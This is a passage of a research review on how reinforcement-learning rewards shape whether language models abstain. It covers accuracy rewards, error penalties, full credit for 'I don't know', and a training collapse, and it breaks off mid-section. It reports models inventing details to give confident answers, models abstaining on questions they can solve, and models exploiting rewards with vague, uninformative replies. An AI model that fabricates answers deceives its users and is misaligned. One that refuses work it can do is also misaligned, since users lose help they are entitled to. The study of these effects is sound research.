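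Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. That average comes from only two comparisons, one between a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and the Llama model it was built on, and one between s1.1 and Qwen2.5, which both have 32 billion parameters. Both reasoning models learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, not from rewards of their own, so the figure is only indirect evidence about accuracy rewards.

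The Tulu 3 models provide a more direct test, because their developers published a copy from each stage of training. Abstention rose on most kinds of question as the models trained on example responses and then on preferences between responses, but it fell in the last stage, which rewarded accuracy on maths and instruction-following tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

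The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it abstained on the unanswerable ones only as often as before or less.

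Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of the reward. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the accuracy reward gave that reply no credit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. When the researchers tested all four trained models on three sets of unanswerable questions, nine of the twelve refusal rates were 2% or lower.

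The effect can extend beyond the training task. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on grade-school maths, without any tools, made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available.

An accuracy reward can still reduce errors if the model learns to answer more questions correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. The accuracy reward raised correct answers from 48.8% to 60.3% and lowered wrong ones from 43.5% to 39.5%. But the model also almost stopped abstaining, with its abstention rate falling from about 8% to 0.2%.

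### A reward with three values

The main TruthRL experiment used a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is an error penalty of 1. The comparison model got −1 for both abstaining and errors, which is the same as accuracy grading under GRPO.

If the model tries a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once, the accuracy reward gives both attempts −1, so the model learns nothing from them. The ternary reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the error an advantage of −1, which makes the model more likely to abstain next time.

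In a larger group, the effect on abstaining depends on how often the model succeeds. If three of eight attempts are right, one is wrong and four are abstentions, the average reward is 0.25. Abstaining earns less than that, so it becomes less likely. With one right, three wrong and four abstentions, the average is −0.25 and abstaining becomes more likely. The model can therefore learn which questions to skip without anyone labelling them in advance. Wei and colleagues observed roughly this pattern during training. Abstention rose in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer.

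After Llama was trained with the ternary reward, its wrong answers on CRAG with retrieval fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. These changes also include the effect of training in general, so the next table compares the ternary-reward model with the one trained for accuracy. It gives percentages of all questions, all with retrieval. The last column estimates how many right answers the accuracy-trained model would have lost by abstaining at random as often as the ternary-reward model did.

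| Benchmark | Accuracy reward: right, wrong | Ternary reward: right, wrong | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Lost if abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3, 39.5 | 56.6, 19.4 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 14 |
| Natural Questions | 59.5, 40.5 | 53.7, 24.9 | 5.8 | 15.6 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | 62.9, 37.0 | 52.3, 14.9 | 10.6 | 22.1 | 21 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1, 73.7 | 15.0, 15.9 | 11.1 | 57.8 | 18 |

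The model abstained selectively on every benchmark, losing fewer right answers than it would have by abstaining at random. About one in six of its extra abstentions replaced a right answer on CRAG, and about one in three on HotpotQA. These are net figures, because the two models don't succeed on exactly the same questions. The ternary reward gives the better score if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.2 points on CRAG, or about 0.5 on HotpotQA.

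The largest losses of right answers were on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to connect several facts. On MuSiQue, the penalty-trained model lost more than 40% of the right answers that the accuracy-trained model gave. A penalty may discourage answers that take several steps to work out. But the model was trained only on CRAG, so what it learned about when to abstain may instead have transferred less well to these datasets.

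Without retrieved documents, Llama trained with the ternary reward gave 4 fewer right answers and 41 fewer wrong ones per 100 CRAG questions than when trained with the accuracy reward. For Qwen2.5 7B, the reductions were 10 and 56. Wei and colleagues also tried the ternary reward on other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Errors fell in all of them, but fell less in the larger models, which already made fewer errors. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2% and right answers rose by about 2 percentage points. These tests didn't include versions trained with the accuracy reward, so they don't show how many right answers were lost because of the penalty.

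### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B with penalties for errors of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each logic puzzle, the model had to work out from the statements of five to seven islanders which were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty still mattered on puzzles the model never solved.

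The model trained with no penalty for errors almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. Mohamadi and colleagues report error rates below 2% for every penalty from 1 upwards. However, they also report 77.5% correct answers and 19.5% abstentions for a penalty of 1, which leaves 3%, some of which may be responses in the wrong format. The models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 abstained mainly on the harder puzzles, skipping roughly 5–15% of the easy ones and 60–95% of the hard ones.

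About a quarter of the way through training with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles jumped to 97%. It then fell to about 10% by the end, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model had therefore not lost the ability to solve the easy puzzles when it stopped answering them. With a penalty of 20, the model came to abstain on every puzzle and did not start answering again, as discussed in the next section.

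The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results for four of the penalties, with scores in points per 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81 | 25 |
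| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Compared with accuracy training, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by about five per 100 problems and right answers by less than one. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers, but also almost 25 more right ones. Much of that loss was unavoidable because the model abstained on 34 problems per 100. The accuracy-trained model made only 11 errors per 100, so even if the abstentions had covered all of them, 23 right answers would have been lost. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still had the best score when each error lost 10 points. The researchers used the same problems to decide when to stop training and to measure these results, which may slightly inflate the results for all four models.

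The researchers also tried to train one model to handle every penalty. Each training problem stated a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, much like an open rubric. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. Training with stated penalties therefore made abstention more responsive to the penalty than it is in many prompted models, but the model still didn't follow the threshold closely.

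### Changing the reward for abstaining

Researchers can also keep the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and vary the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, answering is better when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. This is equivalent to an error penalty of (1 + r)/(1 − r). In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion in this way on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table compares their results with those of a similar test from TruthRL. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

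| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty L | Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Granite 2B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7, 26.9, 15.4 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 | 49.1, 50.8, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | not tested | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6, 19.4, 24.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | not tested | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5, 15.8, 33.7 | not tested | not tested |

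All three models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but they gave up very different numbers of right answers. When the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, Llama withheld about 10 more answers per 100 questions, 63% of which would have been right. The higher reward meant that the model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 75%, up from 50%, so it should have withheld answers with a chance between those two values. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but their score subtracts 1 point for an error, which matches that reward. If an error lost 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher.

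Qwen3 benefited less. Before training, with an "I don't know" option available, it answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, its accuracy was almost 10 points lower and its error rate was practically unchanged. With a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1 point. Part of the drop in accuracy may have come from the training itself, because accuracy also fell when the reward discouraged abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

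Granite's abstention rate rose abruptly, from 7% when the reward for abstaining was −0.25 to 78% at 0 and 100% at 0.3. Before training, it had answered only 44.8% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy has good reason to abstain often when the threshold is 65%, but not on questions it can answer reliably.

On MATH, by contrast, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Although the training penalized both errors and abstentions, Granite still learned to solve more problems. After training with a reward of −0.25, it solved 66% of them instead of 46%, so its errors fell from 54% to 34% even though it never abstained.

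To make abstention more common, Jha and colleagues first taught Granite to imitate example answers in which a random 30% were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it was right on 35% of the MATH problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points, which is true relative to the untrained model. The model that had only reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, although its reward for abstaining was slightly different. Compared with that model, the one taught to abstain first gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems, so Granite could have learned to solve most of the problems it newly declined.

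### Full credit for abstaining

A more generous reward gives an abstention as many points as a correct answer. If this applied to every question, a model could get the maximum score by always abstaining, so researchers have added a safeguard against this.

Song and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" only on unanswerable problems. They replaced 10% of their training problems with versions that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. "I don't know" earned 1 on these problems, and any answer earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8% with ordinary training. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on one set of answerable competition problems, but fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths and from 57% to 50% on another competition set. Llama 3.1 8B responded similarly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model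 declined almost nothing until unanswerable problems made up 30% of training.

This reward can make a model give up on a solvable problem. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance to a problem being unanswerable and has a 20% chance of solving it if it is answerable. "I don't know" earns 0.2 on average, while an attempt earns 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Some labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and found that about 13% failed, so the training probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems. Training on more unanswerable problems caused a larger drop in accuracy on answerable ones. When unanswerable problems made up half of the training set, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

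The trained Qwen model also declined to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were about maths, so the model might instead have learned to decline factual questions in general.

A variant of TruthRL based the credit for abstaining on what the model knew before training. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. Adding this to the accuracy reward lowered errors on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6% and correct answers from 60.3% to 58.0%. Adding it to the ternary reward raised errors from 19.4% to 21.9% and lowered correct answers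 from 56.6% to 54.6%. The researchers blame the fixed labels, because a model that learned to answer a labelled question during training still lost a point for answering it correctly.

A model trained to copy "I don't know" as the answer to the labelled questions abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, although it had got 83.0% of them right before this training. When trained with the ternary reward instead, the model got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

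Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a model full credit whenever it abstained. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 0 if anything in a response contradicts retrieved web pages and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. To keep the model answering, the researchers subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's responses become less like those of the model they started with.

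In theory, a model does best under this combination by making wrong answers rare and keeping correct answers and abstentions in the same proportion to each other as before. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong the rest of the time. Without the wrong answers, it would be right 92% of the time and abstain 8%. If it instead started out right 2% of the time and abstaining 8%, it would end up abstaining 80% of the time. The method therefore needs a starting model that already abstains occasionally, which Granite did not do on MATH.

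The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary user requests, then tested them on short questions and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, the larger model's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right ones from about 49% to 44%. If the model had abstained equally often but at random, it would have lost about 10 right answers per 100 questions on PopQA and 13 on GPQA, instead of about 2 and 5.

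When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to give its best guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it still had the knowledge it sometimes withheld. Its maths and programming scores also stayed about the same. These results depend on a strong enough KL penalty. In one test with a weaker penalty, the model avoided contradictions by writing very short, uninformative responses.

### Hopeless questions and hard ones

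Abstaining is most useful on questions that the model can't answer under any reward. Wei and colleagues tested their models on a set of CRAG questions that almost no method got right. The accuracy-trained model gave wrong answers to nearly all of them, while the model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest. The penalty therefore reduced errors on these questions with almost no loss of right answers.

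The logic puzzles show that a model can solve many difficult questions. The accuracy-trained model solved 84% of all the puzzles, a third of which were hard. Even if all its errors were on hard puzzles, it must have solved about half of them. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles. At that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right isn't worth giving, so abstaining was consistent with its reward. But because the model attempted so few hard puzzles, it also had little opportunity to get better at them.

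Mohamadi and colleagues also tested letting a model try again after it abstained. They gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts at each puzzle and kept the first answer it gave. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so the model eventually solved almost four fifths of the puzzles it had first declined. On MATH, where the model had abstained on only 6% of the problems, allowing up to 16 attempts raised right answers from 87.6% to 90.3%, and the model needed an average of 1.43 attempts per problem.

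## Training experiments: error penalties that make a model stop answering

Under an error penalty of 20, a rational test-taker would answer only the questions it had at least about a 95% chance of getting right. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with that penalty, it stopped answering altogether, even on the easy puzzles. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen, and call it a collapse. In the worst case, a model comes to abstain on questions it would almost certainly get right.

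A rational test-taker, unlike a model in training, compares its chance of being right with the threshold on each question. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters in small steps, and a step that makes the model less likely to answer one question usually makes it less likely to answer others too.

### How abstaining spreads to solvable questions

Che and colleagues treat abstaining as a single choice that the model makes before it writes anything else. Suppose a training set has 80 hard questions, which the model answers correctly 25% of the time, and 20 easy ones, which it answers correctly 95% of the time. With an error penalty of 4.5, the correctness threshold is 82%. Answering a hard question then scores −3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one scores 0.73. The model scores best by answering only the easy questions, which averages 0.15 points over the whole set.

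If the model had a separate adjustable number for each question, training would produce this policy. It would lower the number for a hard question and raise the number for an easy one, without either change affecting the other. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up on the right side of the threshold, as long as the pull back to its starting behaviour is weak.

The same parameters determine whether a language model answers each question. Che and colleagues represent this with a common level of willingness to answer, plus a limited adjustment that depends on an internal signal of confidence. Per 100 questions, the easy ones push the common level up by 14.5 points and the hard ones push it down by 250, so it falls, and the probability of answering the easy questions falls with it. A larger adjustment for confidence could keep that probability higher for easy questions than for the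 rest, but the adjustment grows too slowly to make up for the drop.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse occurs only if three conditions hold. First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right across the training questions is below the correctness threshold. In the example, the average is 39% and the threshold is 82%. Second, the model must treat abstaining as a discrete choice. Third, it must judge all questions through the same limited signal.

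### Why training does not undo the collapse

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). The starting value of v is v₀. Training usually includes a KL penalty like the one Chen and colleagues used, and β is its weight. For a question with a chance p of being right, the push on v is

a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)p − L − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket, (1 + L)p − L, is the expected score for answering. It is positive for the easy questions and negative for the hard ones. The second part pulls the model back toward the starting model, so it raises v when v is below v₀.

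The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward part and the KL part. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The reward part shrinks because the model has to try a question to learn that answering earns reward. The KL part shrinks too, even though developers rely on it to keep a model close to where it started.

The KL penalty is also too small to outweigh the gain from total abstention. If a model that starts out answering 88% of questions switches to always abstaining, the KL divergence is 2.12. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range of weights, so the penalty subtracts at most 0.11 points per question, while the switch saves about 2.1 points in the example. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, so the model would keep answering at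 least occasionally, but standard training doesn't use that version.

A developer who watches only the average reward would see steady improvement. The table continues the example, and its first four rows assume that the model answers easy and hard questions equally often.

| What the model answers | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Every question | −2.36 |
| Half of the questions | −1.18 |
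| One question in 10 | −0.24 |
| One question in 100 | −0.02 |
| Only the easy questions | +0.15 |

Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Near total abstention, the push on the common level and the effect of each unit of push are both proportional to the remaining loss, so the loss falls at a rate proportional to its square. Each halving of the loss takes about as long as all the training before it. The curve flattens just below zero, much like that of a run in which learning has finished. Only a record of coverage would show that the model had stopped answering.

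The collapse can end, because the adjustment for confidence keeps growing and eventually the easy questions outweigh the hard ones. But the adjustment grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the time needed rises exponentially with the size of the adjustment required and can be longer than any realistic training run. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the best policy answered 47% of the questions, but the trained policy still answered none after 10,000 units of training time. With a penalty of 1, the same simulated model did not collapse, because its average accuracy of 55% was above the threshold.

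### How normalisation can replace the chosen penalty

The argument so far has not involved GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which causes a separate problem. Yang and colleagues' result, described earlier, covered groups that contain only abstentions and errors. Che and colleagues extend it to any group in which the model answers just once.

Suppose the model abstains on seven of eight attempts and answers wrongly on the eighth. The mean reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, whatever L is. If that answer is right instead, its advantage is about +2.6. Right and wrong answers then have advantages of the same size, as they would with a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

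For example, with a penalty of 4.5, answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses 0.65 points on average. Yet while the model rarely answers, normalised training makes answering more likely. Once groups contain several answers, the size of the penalty matters again and training makes answering less likely. The model settles at an answer rate that depends on the number of attempts per group and is lower for larger groups. A mild penalty produces the opposite distortion. A penalty of 0.25 makes a question with a 40% chance of success worth answering, but if the model seldom answers it, training makes answers even rarer.

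To test this, Che and colleagues kept the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed and trained only a four-parameter rule for deciding when it should answer. When the model rarely answered, changing the penalty made almost no difference to the push. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 attempts shifted the answer rate at which the penalty stopped making much difference by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

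Some training systems discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse, because the model moves just as far towards abstaining for the same number of attempts. Dropping the division restores the size of the penalty, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that large penalties can then dominate training when one model must learn many thresholds. An error at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points.

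Normalisation also complicates attempts to adjust the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) describes an abstention reward that rises as the model's estimated accuracy on a question falls. On hard questions, the larger reward raises the group's mean and so reduces the advantage of any right answer. In a test, this adjustment lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with a fixed ternary reward.

### Collapse in a language model

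Che and colleagues then trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's parameters on factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5. They chose the questions to meet the condition for collapse. On 80% of them, the model was initially right 15–35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure its exact probability of answering. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the result.

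The researchers tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer these questions correctly. When the researchers made it answer, between 94% and 97% of its responses were right, both early in training and at the end. They collected 256 responses per question at each check. Depending on the run, the model's accuracy stayed above the 82% threshold at every check on 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, even after allowing for sampling error.

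A control experiment showed that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. The researchers repeated each run with the same random choices but removed that signal, keeping the KL penalty on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 throughout.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the researchers measured the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change training would make. The reward part was exactly zero and the KL part was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward part was 108. Average reward rose early in training in two of the three collapsed runs, as the theory predicts. The third run collapsed too quickly to show a rise over the period measured.

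Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, also collapsed but later recovered. It was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering dropped within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began answering again, and the median returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could have answered. In the control, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.000. Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so the timing of the recovery might differ in another run.

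These experiments show that a full language model can collapse, but not how often ordinary training causes it. Both models came from one family and gave short factual answers. The researchers chose the mixture of questions to satisfy the condition. Models can usually phrase a refusal in many ways and may reason before declining, but these had to choose immediately between two symbols. The proof for complete responses also assumes that separate parameters produce answers and refusals. Ordinary language models don't meet that assumption, so these experiments are the only evidence that the collapse extends to them.

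Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had a related problem when they tried to teach models to choose a safe fallback on tasks the models were likely to fail. They rewarded the fallback less than success but more than failure, and this made ordinary training brittle. They attribute the brittleness to unfavourable optimisation dynamics.

### The break-even penalty on grade-school maths

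The main theorem of Che and colleagues treats the model's chance of being right as fixed, but training can raise that chance. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a model improves while the penalty pushes it towards abstaining. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and told it to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure.

Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. The break-even penalty, at which the correctness threshold equals this accuracy, is

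p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value, then tested it on 500 other problems. Before training, the model had abstained on 2% of these problems. The third column of the table is calculated from the model's initial accuracy.

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | Initial score for answering everything | Abstention after training |
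|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 37% | 0.53 | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 65% | 0.14 | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 75% | −0.18 | 6% |
| 9.38 (4 times) | 90% | −2.10 | at least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every one of the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Answering these problems was almost certainly worthwhile, but the average result had determined the model's behaviour on them.

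At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering everything also lost points at first, but the model answered 94% of the problems. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered rose above the 75% threshold within 40 steps, after which answering gained points. Under the highest penalty, accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but answering gained points only above 90%. The model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, so it could no longer improve.

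Accuracy on attempted problems can rise because a model skips the hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this using the lowest penalty, under which the model hardly abstained. Its accuracy still rose from 71% to 79% within 40 steps in one run and from 73% to 79% within 60 steps in the other, so most of the improvement was probably real. The model that stayed just above break-even also abstained fairly selectively, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training and 1% of the others.

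In this experiment, the point of collapse lies somewhere between error penalties of 2.93 and 9.38, and the result at 2.93 comes from a single run.

### When improvement can outrun the penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov derive the break-even penalty from a more general comparison. One response earns a certain payment b, and another earns r only if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability p. Training favours the second response when

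pr/b > 1.

This applies to abstaining if L is added to every score. "I don't know" then always earns L, a right answer earns 1 + L and a wrong one earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above the usual threshold, L/(1 + L). In seven sets of experiments covering logic, programming and maths, no run that started above the break-even ratio collapsed.

Below break-even, the model makes fewer attempts because the guaranteed reward for abstaining is higher than the expected reward for answering. At the same time, the attempts it still makes succeed more often. The model recovers if p rises far enough while attempts are still common. If the attempts disappear first, it can't improve further because it has none left to learn from.

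The clearest test of this used a logic task in which the model judged whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. Answering that it followed always earned at least 0.6 points. Answering that it did not follow earned more, but only with a valid demonstration. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a "lottery" that rewarded the second answer at random, as often as the untrained model's demonstrations were valid. The lottery had the same expected reward as the original rule at the start of training, but better demonstrations did not increase it.

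With pr/b at 0.95, just below break-even, all four models trained with the checker at first stopped giving many of their correct "does not follow" answers. At their lowest, they gave that answer on between 6% and 48% of the statements that didn't follow, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four models trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. The models trained with the checker recovered because their skill improved, but this was enough only because pr/b was close to break-even. With pr/b at 0.80, the models trained with the checker collapsed too. Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery for the maths problems, so the evidence for the same explanation there is the timing of the rise in accuracy.

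The full version of their condition also allows for influence between questions:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards questions on which the model still gives both responses. The term κ measures the push from other questions, on which the certain response is correct. It is zero for the maths problems because they all had answers. Adding unanswerable problems, on which "I don't know" is correct, would make it nonzero.

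Bottman and Oblomkov used a programming task in which a model could either call a program correct, for a guaranteed reward, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed. They measured how training updates on correct programs affected the model's verdict on buggy ones. In two models, the effect was about 90% and 99% as large as that of updates on other buggy programs. This supports the assumption by Che and colleagues that the same parameters control such a choice across questions, although the choice in this task was not whether to abstain.

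With pr/b at 1.25, one of these models went from identifying 66% of the buggy programs to 0%, then climbed back to 39% by the end of training. When the training set contained no correct programs, the model identified 92% of the buggy ones after ten steps, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

On the easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. After the collapse, the models called almost every statement true, but the classifier still ranked a true statement above a false one at least 92% of the time. Like the forced answers in the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment, this suggests that the collapse changes which response a model gives more than its ability to work out the answer.

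### Why milder penalties often work

Error penalties don't always make a model stop answering. The ternary reward in TruthRL reduced errors while the model still answered most questions, and *TIAR* also succeeded with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because normalisation leaves a penalty of 1 unchanged, and with that penalty, answering everything loses points only if average accuracy is below 50%. They suggest that carefully chosen questions or retrieved documents may have kept accuracy above that level.

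A penalty of 1 can still make a model stop answering if its accuracy is lower. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and described an "abstention trap". Early in training, among the groups that affected abstaining, the most common contained only errors and abstentions, and all of these pushed the model towards abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on every question when the researchers used small batches of 64. In their main comparison, it abstained on 54% of questions and answered 34.9% correctly, down from 38.7% before training. Training the same model with an accuracy reward raised its share of correct answers to 56.3%, so the penalty had led it to decline many questions it could have learned to answer.

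The next table compares these results with the earlier experiments by Wei and colleagues on CRAG and by Jha and colleagues on MedMCQA. Initial accuracy is the share of attempted questions that the model got right before training, except for Granite, where it is the share of all questions.

| Model and questions | Equivalent penalty L | Correctness threshold | Initial accuracy | Abstention after training |
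|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 0.6 | 38% | 45% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 1 | 50% | 45% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 1.86 | 65% | 45% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | 1.86 | 65% | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 1 | 50% | 34% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 1 | 50% | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 1 | 50% | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 3 | 75% | 53% | 34% |

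Most rows fit the condition. Models whose initial accuracy was above the threshold abstained on less than half of the questions, and Granite changed suddenly as the threshold passed its initial accuracy. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways and high abstention can be the right policy for a model that knows little.

The last row shows that starting below the threshold does not by itself predict a collapse. Llama's accuracy started well below the 75% threshold, but the model still answered two thirds of the questions and got 76% of those right. Improved skill can't fully explain this, since even the accuracy reward raised its accuracy only to 60%. The retrieved documents may have made it easier for the model to tell which questions it could answer, so that learning to abstain on the others had less effect on these.

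The logic puzzle results are also not fully explained. The accuracy-trained model's success rate of 84% was below the thresholds for penalties of 10 and 20 (91% and 95%), but only the penalty of 20 caused a lasting collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the difference could depend on whether the model's skill improves fast enough before it stops attempting answers, but they did not test this on the puzzles.

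A developer can estimate the risk that a model will stop answering before training it, by scoring the starting model on the training questions with the planned penalty. Che and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AA-Omniscience, on which almost all of the first models scored zero or less. If those models abstain whenever their confidence falls below a sharp cutoff, training on such questions would initially push most of them towards abstaining. But an easier training set could put the same models above the threshold.

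## Experiments with long answers: hedged wording, vagueness and missing detail

Most of the training experiments so far used questions with one short answer, which a model either gives or withholds. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and a model can make fewer errors in it without saying "I don't know" by leaving out whatever it is unsure of, writing in generalities, or qualifying everything. A grader therefore has to check for missing information as well as errors.

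### Precision and detail

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and detail is the number of true claims. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a lawyer. The model can make 10 relevant claims that are certainly true, 20 that each have an 80% chance of being true and 30 that each have a 40% chance. It can also state many true facts about the law in general. The table gives the expected results for five answers.

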